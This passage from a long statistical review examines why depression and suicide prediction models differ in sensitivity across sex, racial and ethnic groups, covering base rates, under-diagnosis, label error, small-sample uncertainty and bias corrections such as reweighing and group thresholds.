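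Kitchen and colleagues found much larger differences by medical history. Their models generally detected suicide better among people with psychiatric diagnoses, with differences of up to 0.557. Suicide was also more common among people with these diagnoses, so base rates probably contributed. Kitchen and colleagues also point to missing information, because people who rarely see a doctor have few entries in their records for a model to use. Missing information may also explain the results for patients with no recorded race in Coley and colleagues' data.

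The other study that found little racial difference covers a much narrower group. Huang, Goodin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients With Posttraumatic Stress*, followed 5,578 adults in Florida's Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes) who had post-traumatic stress disorder and an opioid prescription. The label was suicidal thoughts, a suicide attempt or a suicide death recorded in a hospital or emergency department, and 12.7 per cent of the patients had at least one such event.

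Huang and colleagues' random forest had a sensitivity of 65.0 per cent and a specificity of 87.6 per cent over six-month periods. In a later group of 4,849 patients, sensitivity was 65.3 per cent and specificity was 88.2 per cent. They report that false-negative rates, false-positive rates, AUCs and calibration were comparable for Black and White patients in both the earlier and later groups.

This is better evidence of equal performance than a result from a handful of deaths, but it does not rule out a moderate gap. The later group had about 740 six-month periods with an event. If Black patients, who made up 23 per cent of the group, had a proportionate share of these, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity would be about 8 percentage points either way. The study's narrow scope may also have helped to make performance equal. All the patients had the same diagnosis, the same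 insurer and regular contact with doctors, which removes some of the differences in access that distort base rates elsewhere. It is not clear from the article whether Black and White patients had similar base rates, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the base-rate explanation.

### Postpartum depression under two labels

Two studies of depression after childbirth come close to testing that explanation directly. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models of Postpartum* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used Medicaid insurance records for 573,634 US women who gave birth between 2014 and 2018, and its label was depression that a clinician had recognised. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used records of 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that screens everyone who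 has a live birth. Its label was a positive result on the PHQ-9 or the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire for new mothers, so patients could be labelled even if they had not sought help and no doctor had noticed the illness.

| | Park and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Black and White women | Racial and ethnic minority patients and non-Hispanic White patients |
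| Group with the higher base rate | White women | Minority patients |
| Odds ratio for a positive label | 2.06 | 1.47 (PHQ-9), 1.38 (Edinburgh scale) |
| Group with the higher sensitivity | White women | Minority patients |
| Gap before correction | 19 percentage points | 18.4 percentage points |

The sensitivity gaps in the two studies are almost the same size but in opposite directions, and in each study the group with the higher base rate had the higher sensitivity. Park and colleagues' logistic regression model also flagged Black women less than a third as often as White women. Wong and colleagues' models flagged minority patients more often than White patients, by 23.8 percentage points on average. Reweighing the training data removed most of the gap in both studies.

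Wong and colleagues' models were weak, with average AUCs between 0.602 and 0.635, and weak models tend to widen base-rate gaps. The researchers also balanced the two outcomes in the training data by discarding negative cases, which has much the same effect as class weighting. Under these conditions the formula gives a gap of about 30 points, so the observed gap was smaller than a calibrated model would have produced.

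The comparison is uncontrolled, because the studies covered different women and Wong and colleagues' minority group included Asian and Hispanic patients as well as Black patients. Still, the reversal is hard to explain if models are inherently worse at detecting depression in minority women.

Access to care is one reason why labels from medical records can differ from questionnaire results. In research that the Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health publicised, 67 per cent of White respondents with depressive symptoms received mental-health treatment after giving birth, compared with 37 per cent of Black and Hispanic respondents with such symptoms. The study found no significant racial difference in diagnoses, so access to care may affect labels based on treatment more than those based on diagnosis.

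In an earlier study of pregnant women in Chicago, Huang, Alvernaz and colleagues concluded that their model was biased against Black and Latina women because its AUC was lower for them. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model may still have missed fewer cases among these women, while raising more false alarms.

### Depression during cancer treatment

In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which patients would be diagnosed with depression within a month of starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Of 16,159 patients at three Californian health-care organisations, 437 received this diagnosis. The rate was 3.2 per cent for women and 2.2 per cent for men, a ratio similar to that in UK Biobank.

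The study's best model ranked patients by risk about equally well for both sexes, with an AUC of 0.74 for women and 0.73 for men. But it underestimated risk for women and overestimated it for men, even though sex was one of its inputs. It also underestimated risk for Black patients and overestimated it for Asian patients. Fewer than 20 Black patients had depression, so the AUC of 0.92 for Black patients, the highest of any group, is unreliable.

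A model that underestimates women's risk does not necessarily have lower sensitivity for women than for men. If the model were calibrated for both sexes, the formula would give a sensitivity of 70 per cent for women and 54 per cent for men at a threshold of 3 per cent. Scoring women too low and men too high brings these figures closer together. De Hond and colleagues report only the sensitivity for all patients, which is 63 per cent at this threshold, so the size of any gap between the sexes is unknown.

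### Which results fit the base-rate explanation?

The table covers the racial and sex comparisons in which researchers reported or described sensitivity or error rates for each group.

| Comparison | Group with lower sensitivity | Could base rates explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Coley and colleagues: Black and White patients | Black patients | Yes, most of the gap |
| Park and colleagues: Black and White women | Black women | Yes |
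| Wong and colleagues: minority and White patients | White patients | Yes |
| Coley and colleagues: patients with no recorded race | Patients with no recorded race | No, their base rate was the highest |
| Coley and colleagues: American Indian or Alaska Native and White patients | American Indian or Alaska Native patients | No, the base rates were too similar, but there were very few deaths |
| Josselyn and colleagues: Black and White patients in mental-health clinics | Black patients | Probably not, but there were only 12 Black patients with an attempt |
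| Coley and colleagues: Hispanic and White patients | No clear gap | No, base rates predict a large gap |
| Kitchen and colleagues: sex and race | Almost no gap | No, base rates predict a gap, but the study design may have hidden it |
| Huang and colleagues: Black and White patients | No clear gap | Unknown without base rates for each group |

Lowering the threshold for patients with no recorded race would flag more of those who die by suicide. But because the model's AUC for this group is 0.640, it would also produce many more false alarms than reaching the same sensitivity would among White patients. Predicting risk more accurately for patients with no recorded race requires better information in their records, or a model that works with less of it.

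## How far can the measured gaps be trusted?

The sex gaps in NHANES and UK Biobank come from thousands of cases, so chance cannot explain them. Most of the gaps between ethnic groups, and the one between nationalities, come from a few hundred cases or fewer and are much less certain. Larger samples would reduce that uncertainty, but they wouldn't fix a problem that affects every gap. Researchers train and test the models on recorded illness, so a person whose depression nobody has recorded counts as healthy. If a model fails to flag that person, its measured sensitivity doesn't fall, and if it does flag them, the result counts as a false alarm.

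Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain errors because some come from questionnaires, but they regard correcting such errors as beyond the scope of their study.

### How under-diagnosis can create a gap

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, 100 of whom have depression. Doctors diagnose 80 of the 100 in group A but only 50 in group B. The recorded base rates are therefore 8 and 5 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent in both groups. If a model has an AUC of 0.80 in each group and its threshold is the overall recorded rate of 6.5 per cent, the normal-distribution formula gives a sensitivity of 0.78 for group A and 0.64 for group B.

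If undiagnosed cases resemble diagnosed ones, the model flags the same share of both, so the measured sensitivities are correct and the model finds 78 depressed people in group A but only 64 in group B. The recorded base rates, however, make depression look rarer in group B when it only goes undiagnosed more often. About 32 of the 193 apparent false alarms in group B would be people with undiagnosed depression, compared with 16 of 315 in group A.

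Undiagnosed cases may instead be harder to detect, for example because their symptoms are less typical. If the model flagged only 40 per cent of them in each group, its true sensitivity would be 0.71 in group A and 0.52 in group B. The real gap would be 0.19, but researchers would still measure 0.14. Under-diagnosis can also hide a gap completely. If the model flagged 75 per cent of diagnosed cases and 40 per cent of undiagnosed cases in both groups, the measured sensitivity would be 0.75 in both, but the true sensitivity would be 0.68 in group A and 0.58 in group B.

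### Recorded depression in ethnic minority groups

*Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups* (Ronaldson, Ramasawmy and colleagues, July 2026) compared recorded depression across ethnic groups in 502,140 UK Biobank participants. People counted as having a history of depression if it appeared in any of three sources: a diagnostic questionnaire, general-practice records, or a combination of hospital data and their own reports. By this definition, 24.1 per cent of White participants had a history of depression, compared with 16.5 per cent of South Asian and 15.1 per cent of Black participants. People of mixed ethnicity had the highest rate, at 29.4 per cent. After adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and physical illness, the odds of having a history of depression were 0.40 times as high for Black participants as for White participants.

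Ronaldson and colleagues offer three explanations. Depression may really be less common in these groups, existing methods may fail to detect it, or people may under-report their symptoms, perhaps because of stigma. They think their results best support the second.

Other British research makes the first explanation doubtful. Ronaldson and colleagues cite a survey in which 22.7 per cent of Black and 16.2 per cent of White British adults had a common mental disorder. A study of older adults found depressive symptoms in 17.7 per cent of Black Caribbean, 15.5 per cent of South Asian and 9.7 per cent of White European participants. If base rates determine the gap, a model trained on those symptom scores would be less sensitive for White people, while one trained on the UK Biobank records would be less sensitive for Black and South Asian people.

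Part of the difference in UK Biobank may arise because minority participants had fewer chances to be recorded as cases. About 35 per cent of White participants but only 14 per cent of Black participants completed the 2022 mental-health questionnaire, based on the numbers in *The UK Biobank mental health enhancement 2022* (Davis, Coleman and colleagues, 2025). Fewer chances to be recorded cannot explain all of the difference, because Ronaldson and colleagues still found less depression in Black and South Asian participants when they considered only people who had completed a questionnaire, or only people with linked general-practice records.

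The symptoms people reported also differed by ethnic group. Among those with a history of depression, the odds of reporting prolonged sadness were 0.55 times as high for Black as for White participants, and the odds of reporting a prolonged loss of interest were 0.63 times as high. These are the two core symptoms in standard diagnostic criteria. Mainly physical symptoms were more common among Black (29 per cent) and South Asian participants (30 per cent) than among White participants (23 per cent).

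The design of the questionnaire may exaggerate this last difference. Rayner, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Sociodemographic factors associated with treatment-seeking and treatment receipt*, explain that the 2016 version asked about further symptoms only if people first reported a core one, so people who reported neither sadness nor loss of interest were not asked the other depression questions. If the 2022 version worked the same way, groups that reported fewer core symptoms would have more missing answers, as Ronaldson and colleagues found. They acknowledge that missing answers may have made the physical pattern look more common in some minority groups.

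Because of the same design, a person whose depression consists mainly of pain and exhaustion may never qualify as a case on this questionnaire. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* (Rickford, Ramasawmy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 papers on people of South Asian heritage in the UK, Canada, the United States and Australia. Commonly reported symptoms included physical pain, sensations or expressions involving the heart, and repetitive negative thinking. None of these is a criterion for depression in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current diagnostic manual.

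Direct comparisons with White people gave mixed results. The two most recent studies, which considered the symptoms in diagnostic manuals, found no significant difference in physical symptoms. Earlier studies with broader lists found differences. In a 1996 study, Asian patients at two English practices were more likely than White patients to report aches all over the body, a feeling of heat, and a "weak or sinking heart". A comparison limited to the symptoms in the manuals cannot detect differences in other symptoms.

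The review does not show that standard criteria miss most depression in South Asian people. Low mood was still the most widely reported symptom, appearing in 12 of the 14 papers that listed symptoms in South Asian samples. References to the heart can also describe sadness rather than a bodily sensation, as in the Urdu expression "the heart sinks". Rickford and colleagues counted papers rather than patients, so their results do not show how many people standard criteria would miss. Several of them also worked on the UK Biobank study, so the two teams are not independent.

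### Do diagnosis and the PHQ-9 work alike for men and women?

Men are less likely than women to seek help for the same level of symptoms. Rayner and colleagues studied 44,810 UK Biobank participants who met questionnaire criteria for depression or an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. Of these, 83.3 per cent had sought professional help. The odds of having done so were 0.63 times as high for men as for women, which corresponds to roughly 79 per cent of men and 86 per cent of women. The odds for people from ethnic minorities were 0.72 times those for White British people. Among those who sought help, men and people from ethnic minorities were also less likely to receive treatment.

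A difference of this size would explain only a small part of the sex gap in UK Biobank. The women's base rate in Dang and colleagues' data was 1.41 times the men's. If recording followed help-seeking exactly, correcting for it would reduce the ratio to about 1.30 and the formula's predicted gap from 0.10 to 0.08. The real effect could be larger, because the label required a hospital diagnosis or the participant's own report, and someone can seek help without having either.

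In the 2022 questionnaire, Davis and colleagues found a history of depression in 23 per cent of women and 13 per cent of men, a larger ratio than in the recorded labels. If services simply overlooked depressed men, the ratio should have been smaller in the questionnaire, where everyone answered the same questions. The comparison is rough, because the questionnaire covered a whole lifetime and Dang and colleagues counted only later episodes. Men may also under-report symptoms on questionnaires.

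Researchers check whether a questionnaire works alike in two groups by testing for measurement invariance. A questionnaire has this property if people with equally severe depression tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. For the PHQ-9, which provided the NHANES label, most results for men and women are reassuring:

| Study | Population | Result for men and women |
|---|---|---|
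| *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* (2019) | General population, Peru | Scores comparable |
| *Bidimensional structure and measurement equivalence of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* (2021) | Three representative cohorts, Germany | Items ranked in a similar order |
| *Factor structure, measurement invariance, and concurrent validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* (2022) | Psychiatric outpatients, Norway | Scores comparable, women more depressed |
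| *Sex Differences in Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* (2022) | University students, South Africa | Scores comparable, but symptoms grouped differently |

The Peruvian study also cites an exception. Among Dutch primary-care patients at high risk of depression, sleep problems were more closely tied to depression in women, while loss of interest was more closely tied to it in men. There is less evidence on ethnicity. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (2017) cites an earlier comparison of about 300 patients of Surinamese origin with patients of Dutch origin, which found that the PHQ-9 worked the same way in both ethnic groups among women, but only partly so among men.

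These tests can detect when men under-report one symptom relative to the others, but not when they under-report all nine to the same degree, because that would look exactly as if men were less depressed. The tests also cannot detect symptoms that the questionnaire leaves out.

The PHQ-9 also gives positive results for some people without depression. Dang and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88 per cent for major depression. At that specificity, 12 per cent of NHANES participants without depression would score 10 or more. Only 8.7 per cent of all participants scored that high, so the specificity in this population must be above 91 per cent.

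Even so, many of the recorded cases could be false positives, especially among men. If the questionnaire had a specificity of 96 per cent and a sensitivity of 88 per cent for both sexes, about 60 per cent of the men and 34 per cent of the women recorded as cases would not have major depression. A risk model would probably flag these people less often than people who do have it. Its measured sensitivity would then be lower for men even if it detected true depression equally well in both sexes.

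People's answers also change over time. Davis and colleagues compared the responses of 111,275 people who completed questionnaires in both 2016 and 2022. Of the 26,282 who met the criteria for lifetime depression in 2016, 44 per cent no longer did in 2022, although a past episode cannot disappear. This inconsistency limits a model's measured sensitivity. One that predicted the 2022 answers perfectly would identify only 56 per cent of the 2016 cases. But Davis and colleagues found that women and men answered about equally consistently, so the inconsistency probably contributes little to the sex gap.

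### Who volunteers

UK Biobank invited more than nine million people, and 5.5 per cent agreed to take part. According to Davis and colleagues, participants were more likely than the wider population to be women, have more education and live in less deprived areas. The people who completed the mental-health questionnaires were even less representative. For example, 44 per cent of those who completed the 2022 questionnaire had a degree, compared with 32 per cent of the whole cohort.

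Selective volunteering affects the sex gap only if depression changes willingness to volunteer differently in men and women, but a small difference is enough. Suppose the true rates of later depression were 4.5 per cent for women and 4.0 per cent for men. If men who would become depressed were 20 per cent less likely to volunteer than other men, with no such effect in women, the rates in the cohort would be 4.5 and 3.2 per cent, as in Dang and colleagues' data. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the gap in NHANES, which sampled the population at random, suggests that volunteering is not the main cause.

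Rayner and colleagues point out that links between risk factors and illness in UK Biobank often hold in the wider population. For cardiovascular disease, these links were about as strong in UK Biobank as in representative British surveys. Sensitivity gaps may be less likely to hold, because they also depend on base rates. A model could rank people as well in the wider population as in UK Biobank and still have a different sensitivity gap.

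Ethnic comparisons in UK Biobank are partly comparisons between immigrants and people born in the UK. In Ronaldson and colleagues' data, 87 per cent of South Asian and 71 per cent of Black participants were born outside the UK, compared with 5 per cent of White participants. The results may not apply to younger South Asian and Black people who grew up in the UK.

### When a model looks better than it is

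Under-diagnosis can also make a model look more sensitive in the under-diagnosed group. Suppose groups A and B each include 50 people with severe depression and 50 with mild depression, and a model flags 40 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones in each group. Its true sensitivity is 60 per cent in both. In group A, doctors diagnose all the severe cases and 30 of the mild ones, so the measured sensitivity is 65 per cent. In group B, they diagnose only the severe cases, so the measured sensitivity is 80 per cent. This effect opposes the base-rate effect, so under-diagnosis could make a group's measured sensitivity either too high or too low.

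Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, investigated a real case in which a model seemed to work better for a minority. The model predicted persistent opioid use after surgery, using data from 24,040 patients in Michigan, fewer than 5 per cent of whom were Black. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. A second model's AUC was also higher for Black patients (0.71 against 0.59), but the difference was not statistically significant.

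Ladhania and colleagues suspected upstream bias, which enters the data before anyone trains a model, for example through unequal care or unreliable measurement. They matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients who were similar in characteristics such as age, pain and other illnesses. The first model's AUC was 0.88 or 0.89 for the matched White patients, depending on the number of matches, and no longer differed significantly from its AUC for Black patients.

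Ladhania and colleagues attribute the higher AUC for Black patients to greater variation in those patients' risks, which tends to raise a group's AUC. The higher AUC therefore did not mean that Black patients were better off. The researchers argue that people would be better off in a group whose members all have a low risk, even though the model's AUC would be lower there.

The model's sensitivity was also higher for Black patients, and its specificity was lower. Their higher base rate of persistent opioid use (26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for White patients) would produce this pattern. Both differences shrank after matching.

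The evidence for upstream bias is indirect. Much of the difference in AUC remained after matching, which reduced it from about 0.07 to between 0.04 and 0.05. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but this may be partly because the matched comparison included far fewer White patients. Ladhania and colleagues had no individual data on access to care or the reliability of the labels, and they describe their findings as consistent with upstream bias rather than proof of it.

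### How many cases support each gap?

The uncertainty of a group's sensitivity depends on the number of cases in that group, not on the size of the dataset. If a model's sensitivity is s in a group with n cases, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[s(1 − s)/n].

The table applies this formula to Dang and colleagues' data. The case counts are estimates from the reported group sizes and base rates.

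| Group | Approximate number of cases | Margin of error at a sensitivity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| FUUS, foreign students | 52 | ±0.12 |
| LONGSCAN, young men | 78 | ±0.10 |
| LONGSCAN, Black youths | 124 | ±0.08 |
| NHANES, other or multiracial | 240 | ±0.06 |
| UK Biobank, Black | 250 | ±0.06 |
| UK Biobank, Asian | 340 | ±0.05 |
| NHANES, men | 1,160 | ±0.03 |
| UK Biobank, men | 6,900 | ±0.01 |

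These margins account only for sampling error, not for errors in the labels or differences between trained models.

The sex gaps are much larger than their margins of error. The gap is 0.167 in NHANES, with a margin of about 0.03, and 0.41 in LONGSCAN, with a margin of about 0.12. The UK Biobank gap is 0.112, with a margin of about 0.014, so it is clearly above zero but could be on either side of the 0.1 limit that Dang and colleagues use for fairness.

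UK Biobank is large but provides little information about sensitivity among Black participants. Their base rate was 3.2 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for White participants, a difference that would produce a sensitivity gap of about 0.06 under the normal-distribution formula. The margin of error with 250 Black cases is also about 0.06. The study could easily have missed a gap of this size, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that sensitivity was equal. Measuring a sensitivity of 0.7 to within 0.05 takes about 320 cases, which at this base rate would require about 10,000 Black participants, but the sample had about 7,800.

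The nationality result is the least certain of the significant ones, because the study in Nice had only 52 cases among foreign students. If the measured sensitivity for those students was 0.75, its 95% confidence interval would be 0.63 to 0.87. Even if the study had measured exactly the gap of 0.18 between foreign and French students that the base rates predict, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.30.

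### Intervals from cross-validation

Dang and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from the variation between cross-validation folds, the parts into which they split each dataset for testing. Results from different folds are not independent, although a standard calculation treats them as if they were. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of the ten models share most of their training data, and each person's data help test one model and train the other nine.

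Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) explain in *Cross-validation* that results from different folds are correlated, so the usual estimate of their variance is too small. A nominal 95 per cent interval may therefore contain the true value much less than 95 per cent of the time. They propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the variance more accurately.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, on average across 1,833 datasets, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 55 per cent of the time and were too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. A well-known correction for overlapping folds raised coverage only to about 76 per cent.

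Dang and colleagues' overall results do not seem to have such a large error. In NHANES, their interval for balanced accuracy is about as wide as simple sampling error would make it, and in UK Biobank and LONGSCAN it is wider. But in FUUS, the dataset behind the nationality result, the interval extends only 0.017 either way, although sampling error alone would give about 0.022.

The folds are also very small for foreign students. About 52 cases are split across ten folds, so a typical fold has five, and its sensitivity can only be a multiple of 0.2. Dang and colleagues report that the intervals for foreign and French students did not overlap. With groups of these sizes, intervals that only just fail to overlap correspond to a p-value of about 0.01. If both intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.7, the p-value would be about 0.14. The actual intervals may have been further apart, which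 would make the evidence for a difference stronger.

### Why the largest gap grows with the number of groups

Even if a model is equally sensitive in every group, the measured sensitivities vary by chance. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest of them, so adding a group can widen it but never narrow it.

If the true sensitivity is 0.7 in every group and each group has 84 cases, each measured sensitivity has a standard error of 0.05. The average gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivities is then 0.06 with two groups, 0.12 with five and 0.15 with ten. A model with equal sensitivity in five groups would therefore exceed the 0.1 limit more often than not.

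The same problem affects other summaries of group differences. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), every measure tested overestimated the true differences in simulations with different numbers of groups, and mathematical arguments gave the same result for several of the measures. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) says the error also depends on how researchers divide people into groups, so gaps for different groupings can't be compared fairly. A gap across five ethnic groups will tend to look larger than one between two sexes even if the true gaps are equal. The workshop report also warns that an exaggerated gap may lead developers to make unnecessary changes that reduce a model's performance for everyone.

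Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance between groups corrects it for chance. If three groups have measured sensitivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the variance is 0.0100. With a standard error of 0.08 in each group, chance accounts for 0.0064 of this and leaves 0.0036. The estimated standard deviation of the true sensitivities falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

Dang and colleagues used Tukey's test, which partly addresses the problem but does not correct the upward bias in the reported gap. A comparison chosen in advance, such as women's sensitivity minus men's, does not have this bias.

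A perfectly calibrated model can also appear less well calibrated for a minority. Petersen and colleagues note that standard estimates of calibration error are biased by sample size. These estimates compare predicted and observed rates among people with similar scores. When there are few such people, the observed rate differs from the prediction by chance, and differences in either direction count as error. Petersen and colleagues developed a measure that reduces this bias.

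### What a zero can mean

Very small groups can produce extreme results, such as the sensitivity of zero for Black children in the Welsh study's gradient boosting model. The usual margin-of-error formula fails here because it gives a margin of zero when sensitivity is zero, as if the result were certain.

If a model misses all n cases in a group, the exact upper limit on its sensitivity, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 63 per cent for three cases, 26 per cent for ten and 14 per cent for twenty. Missing all ten cases is therefore good evidence against a sensitivity of 70 per cent, but not against one of 20 per cent. A measured sensitivity of zero also makes the equal opportunity difference equal to the highest sensitivity in any other group, so a few people can determine the reported gap for a whole study.

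## Can the gap be closed, and at what cost?

Corrections can close most of the gap, but more people are then wrongly flagged or missed. Dang and colleagues tried five corrections on their depression models, and all five narrowed the differences in sensitivity. Lowering thresholds for under-detected groups and reweighing the training data worked best. Lower thresholds raise more false alarms. To match women's sensitivity in UK Biobank, a model would have to raise about 94 more false alarms per 1,000 men to find about 3 more cases. Reweighing raises fewer false alarms overall but detects fewer depressed women.

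### The five corrections

Three of the corrections change the training data, and a new model then learns from the altered version.

Removal, which Dang and colleagues call suppression, deletes the protected attribute, such as a person's sex, from the model's inputs. This assumes that including the attribute is the main cause of the gap.

Reweighing keeps every person and every input but counts some people more heavily than others. The weight depends on a person's group and outcome:

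weight = (people in the group × people with the outcome) / (all people × people in the group with the outcome)

Cases get a weight above 1 if their group has a low base rate and below 1 if it has a high base rate.

The disparate impact remover deletes the protected attribute and changes the other inputs so that each has the same distribution in every group. It does this by giving the same value to people at the same percentile of their own group, which preserves their rank within that group. For example, a woman with the median income among women and a man with the median income among men would get the same value for income, even if men in the data earn more.

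The other two corrections alter the trained model's outputs without changing the model. Calibrated equalized-odds post-processing adjusts the scores until the groups have, on average, equal false-negative rates or equal false-positive rates. Dang and colleagues chose false-negative rates. The standard version replaces the scores of some randomly chosen people in the better-detected group with that group's average risk, which narrows the gap by discarding information about those people.

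The last method, population sensitivity-guided threshold adjustment, is Dang and colleagues' own. It lowers the threshold for each group whose sensitivity is below the whole population's, until the two sensitivities match in the training data. The group's false-positive rate must not end up much higher than the population's. Every other group keeps the threshold of 0.5.

Dang and colleagues left out corrections that act during training, because these depend on the type of model. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tried such corrections in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, training neural networks on clinical interview transcripts with loss functions that take fairness into account. *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection Using EEG Data* tested five corrections, including some that act during training, on models that detect depression from recordings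 of brain activity.

### Why reweighing works better than removal

Reweighing acts directly on the base rates. With UK Biobank's rates of 4.5 per cent for women, 3.2 per cent for men and 3.93 per cent overall, the weights would be:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Non-cases | 1.01 | 0.99 |

After weighting, the base rate is 3.93 per cent for both sexes. Everyone's log-odds then start from the same point and differ only because of the other inputs. If the AUC is 0.80 for each sex, the normal-distribution formula gives a sensitivity of 0.72 for both, instead of 0.76 for women and 0.66 for men.

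Reweighing has the same result as giving each sex a threshold at its own base rate. But it also worsens calibration within each sex, because the model overestimates men's risk and underestimates women's. Setting separate thresholds explicitly leaves the predicted risks unchanged.

Removing sex from a model's inputs stops the model from using it directly, but the model can still use it indirectly through other inputs that reveal a person's sex. If these inputs let the model recover half of the difference in log-odds between the sexes in UK Biobank, the calculated gap in sensitivity falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

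The disparate impact remover also blocks this indirect route for each input separately, but combinations of inputs could still reveal a person's group. When it succeeds, the model flags the same share of each group. Equal flag rates don't guarantee equal sensitivity, but they nearly produce it when cases are rare and the model ranks people equally well within each group. In UK Biobank, equal flag rates would leave a sensitivity gap of less than 0.01.

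### How the corrections scored

To choose among the corrections, Dang and colleagues combined balanced accuracy (BAcc) and the equal opportunity difference (EOD) in one score:

score = 1.25 × BAcc × (1 − |EOD|) / [0.25 × BAcc + (1 − |EOD|)]

This is a weighted harmonic mean, with four-fifths of the weight on balanced accuracy and one-fifth on fairness. The researchers gave accuracy more weight because a correction that detects fewer ill people overall would be hard to justify in health care.

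The uncorrected UK Biobank model has a balanced accuracy of 0.729 and a sex gap of 0.112, which give it a score of 0.756. Closing the gap without losing accuracy would raise the score to 0.771. A correction that closed the gap completely would still improve the score as long as balanced accuracy stayed above about 0.713.

There were 32 comparisons, one for each combination of model type, dataset and protected attribute.

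| Correction | Comparisons in which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Lower thresholds for under-detected groups | 18 |
| Reweighing | 12 |
| Disparate impact remover | 1 |
| Calibrated equalized-odds post-processing | 1 |
| Removal of the protected attribute | 0 |

Lower thresholds, reweighing and the disparate impact remover generally narrowed the gaps without reducing balanced accuracy, but post-processing usually reduced it. In NHANES, reweighing cut the gap between low- and high-income participants from 0.249 to 0.093. The remaining gap was within the limit of 0.1 but still statistically significant.

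The 18 wins are weaker evidence for the threshold method than they look, because the comparisons reuse the same four groups of people and count a narrow win as much as a large one. Dang and colleagues also designed both the method and the score. They call for further research into when the method does well.

The method raises an under-detected group's sensitivity only to that of the whole population, so it achieves little if that group is most of the population. At the university in Nice, the under-detected students were the French, who made up 92 per cent of the sample. By the formula, overall sensitivity is 0.62, and raising the French students' sensitivity to that level would shrink the calculated gap only from 0.18 to 0.16. Reweighing avoids this problem because it also lowers the scores of the better-detected group.

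Dang and colleagues acknowledge that a good threshold may be hard to find for a group with few members in the training data. A poor threshold for such a group is also hard to detect from balanced accuracy. In UK Biobank, the gap between ethnic groups varied widely across corrections while balanced accuracy hardly changed, because the minority groups are too small to affect it.

### The loss of accuracy in LONGSCAN

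Every method Dang and colleagues used to correct for sex in LONGSCAN significantly reduced balanced accuracy. They attribute this to the small size of the dataset, which may have made it hard for the model to learn the structure of the data.

The base rates suggest a more specific reason, which is that most of the LONGSCAN model's predictive ability may have come from sex alone. At LONGSCAN's recorded rates, flagging every young woman and no young men would give a balanced accuracy of 0.60, and the full model reached only 0.621. If so, any correction that stops the model from relying on sex must give up much of its accuracy. In UK Biobank, flagging all women and no men would give a balanced accuracy of 0.54, far below the model's 0.729.

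The losses calculated from the formula roughly follow the expected pattern. Equalising the base rates would lower balanced accuracy by 0.03 to 0.05 in LONGSCAN, depending on how well the model ranks people within each sex, but by only about 0.002 in UK Biobank. The LONGSCAN estimate is rough because the dataset's case count and base rates are inconsistent.

The combined score can hide such a loss, even though it gives accuracy more weight. The LONGSCAN gap was so large that a model corrected to close it completely would score higher than the uncorrected one even with a balanced accuracy of 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

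### Side effects on other attributes

Each correction dealt with one protected attribute. Dang and colleagues found that gaps on the other attributes often widened, though not consistently. Removal was the most likely to widen them, and the two methods that alter a model's outputs were less likely to do so.

Dang and colleagues suggest that correcting the gap in one attribute may widen the gap in another if the two attributes are negatively correlated. Suppose a model has lower sensitivity for men and for people with high incomes, and most men in the data have low incomes. Lowering the threshold for men would then raise sensitivity mainly for people with low incomes, for whom it was already higher, and widen the sensitivity gap between income groups.

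A possible solution is to treat every combination of attributes as a separate group, but this leaves fewer cases in each group. In NHANES, two sexes, five ethnic groups and two income groups make 20 combinations, with an average of 158 cases each. The "other or multiracial" group's 240 or so cases would be split among four of these combinations.

### Corrected models of depression around childbirth

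Park and colleagues had earlier compared removal with reweighing in postpartum models, using a much larger sample of Black patients. The table gives the logistic regression results for recognised depression and for a second outcome, use of mental-health services. The uncorrected figures for service use come from *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review of such corrections.

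| Outcome | Correction | Black women's flag rate divided by White women's | Black women's sensitivity minus White women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | None | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| | Race removed | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| | Reweighing | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Use of mental-health services | None | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| | Race removed | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| | Reweighing | 0.85 | −0.02 |

Removing the race variable closed about three-quarters of the gap for depression, so that variable must have produced most of the gap. Reweighing closed the rest and slightly reversed the gap.

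In the study by Wong and colleagues, where minority patients had the higher base rate, reweighing turned a sensitivity gap of 18.4 percentage points in their favour into one of 1.8 points against them. The average AUC fell by between 0.004 and 0.026, according to the article's table. (The text attaches the higher AUCs to the reweighed models, but the table is more plausible, since reweighing makes a model ignore a real difference in the data.)

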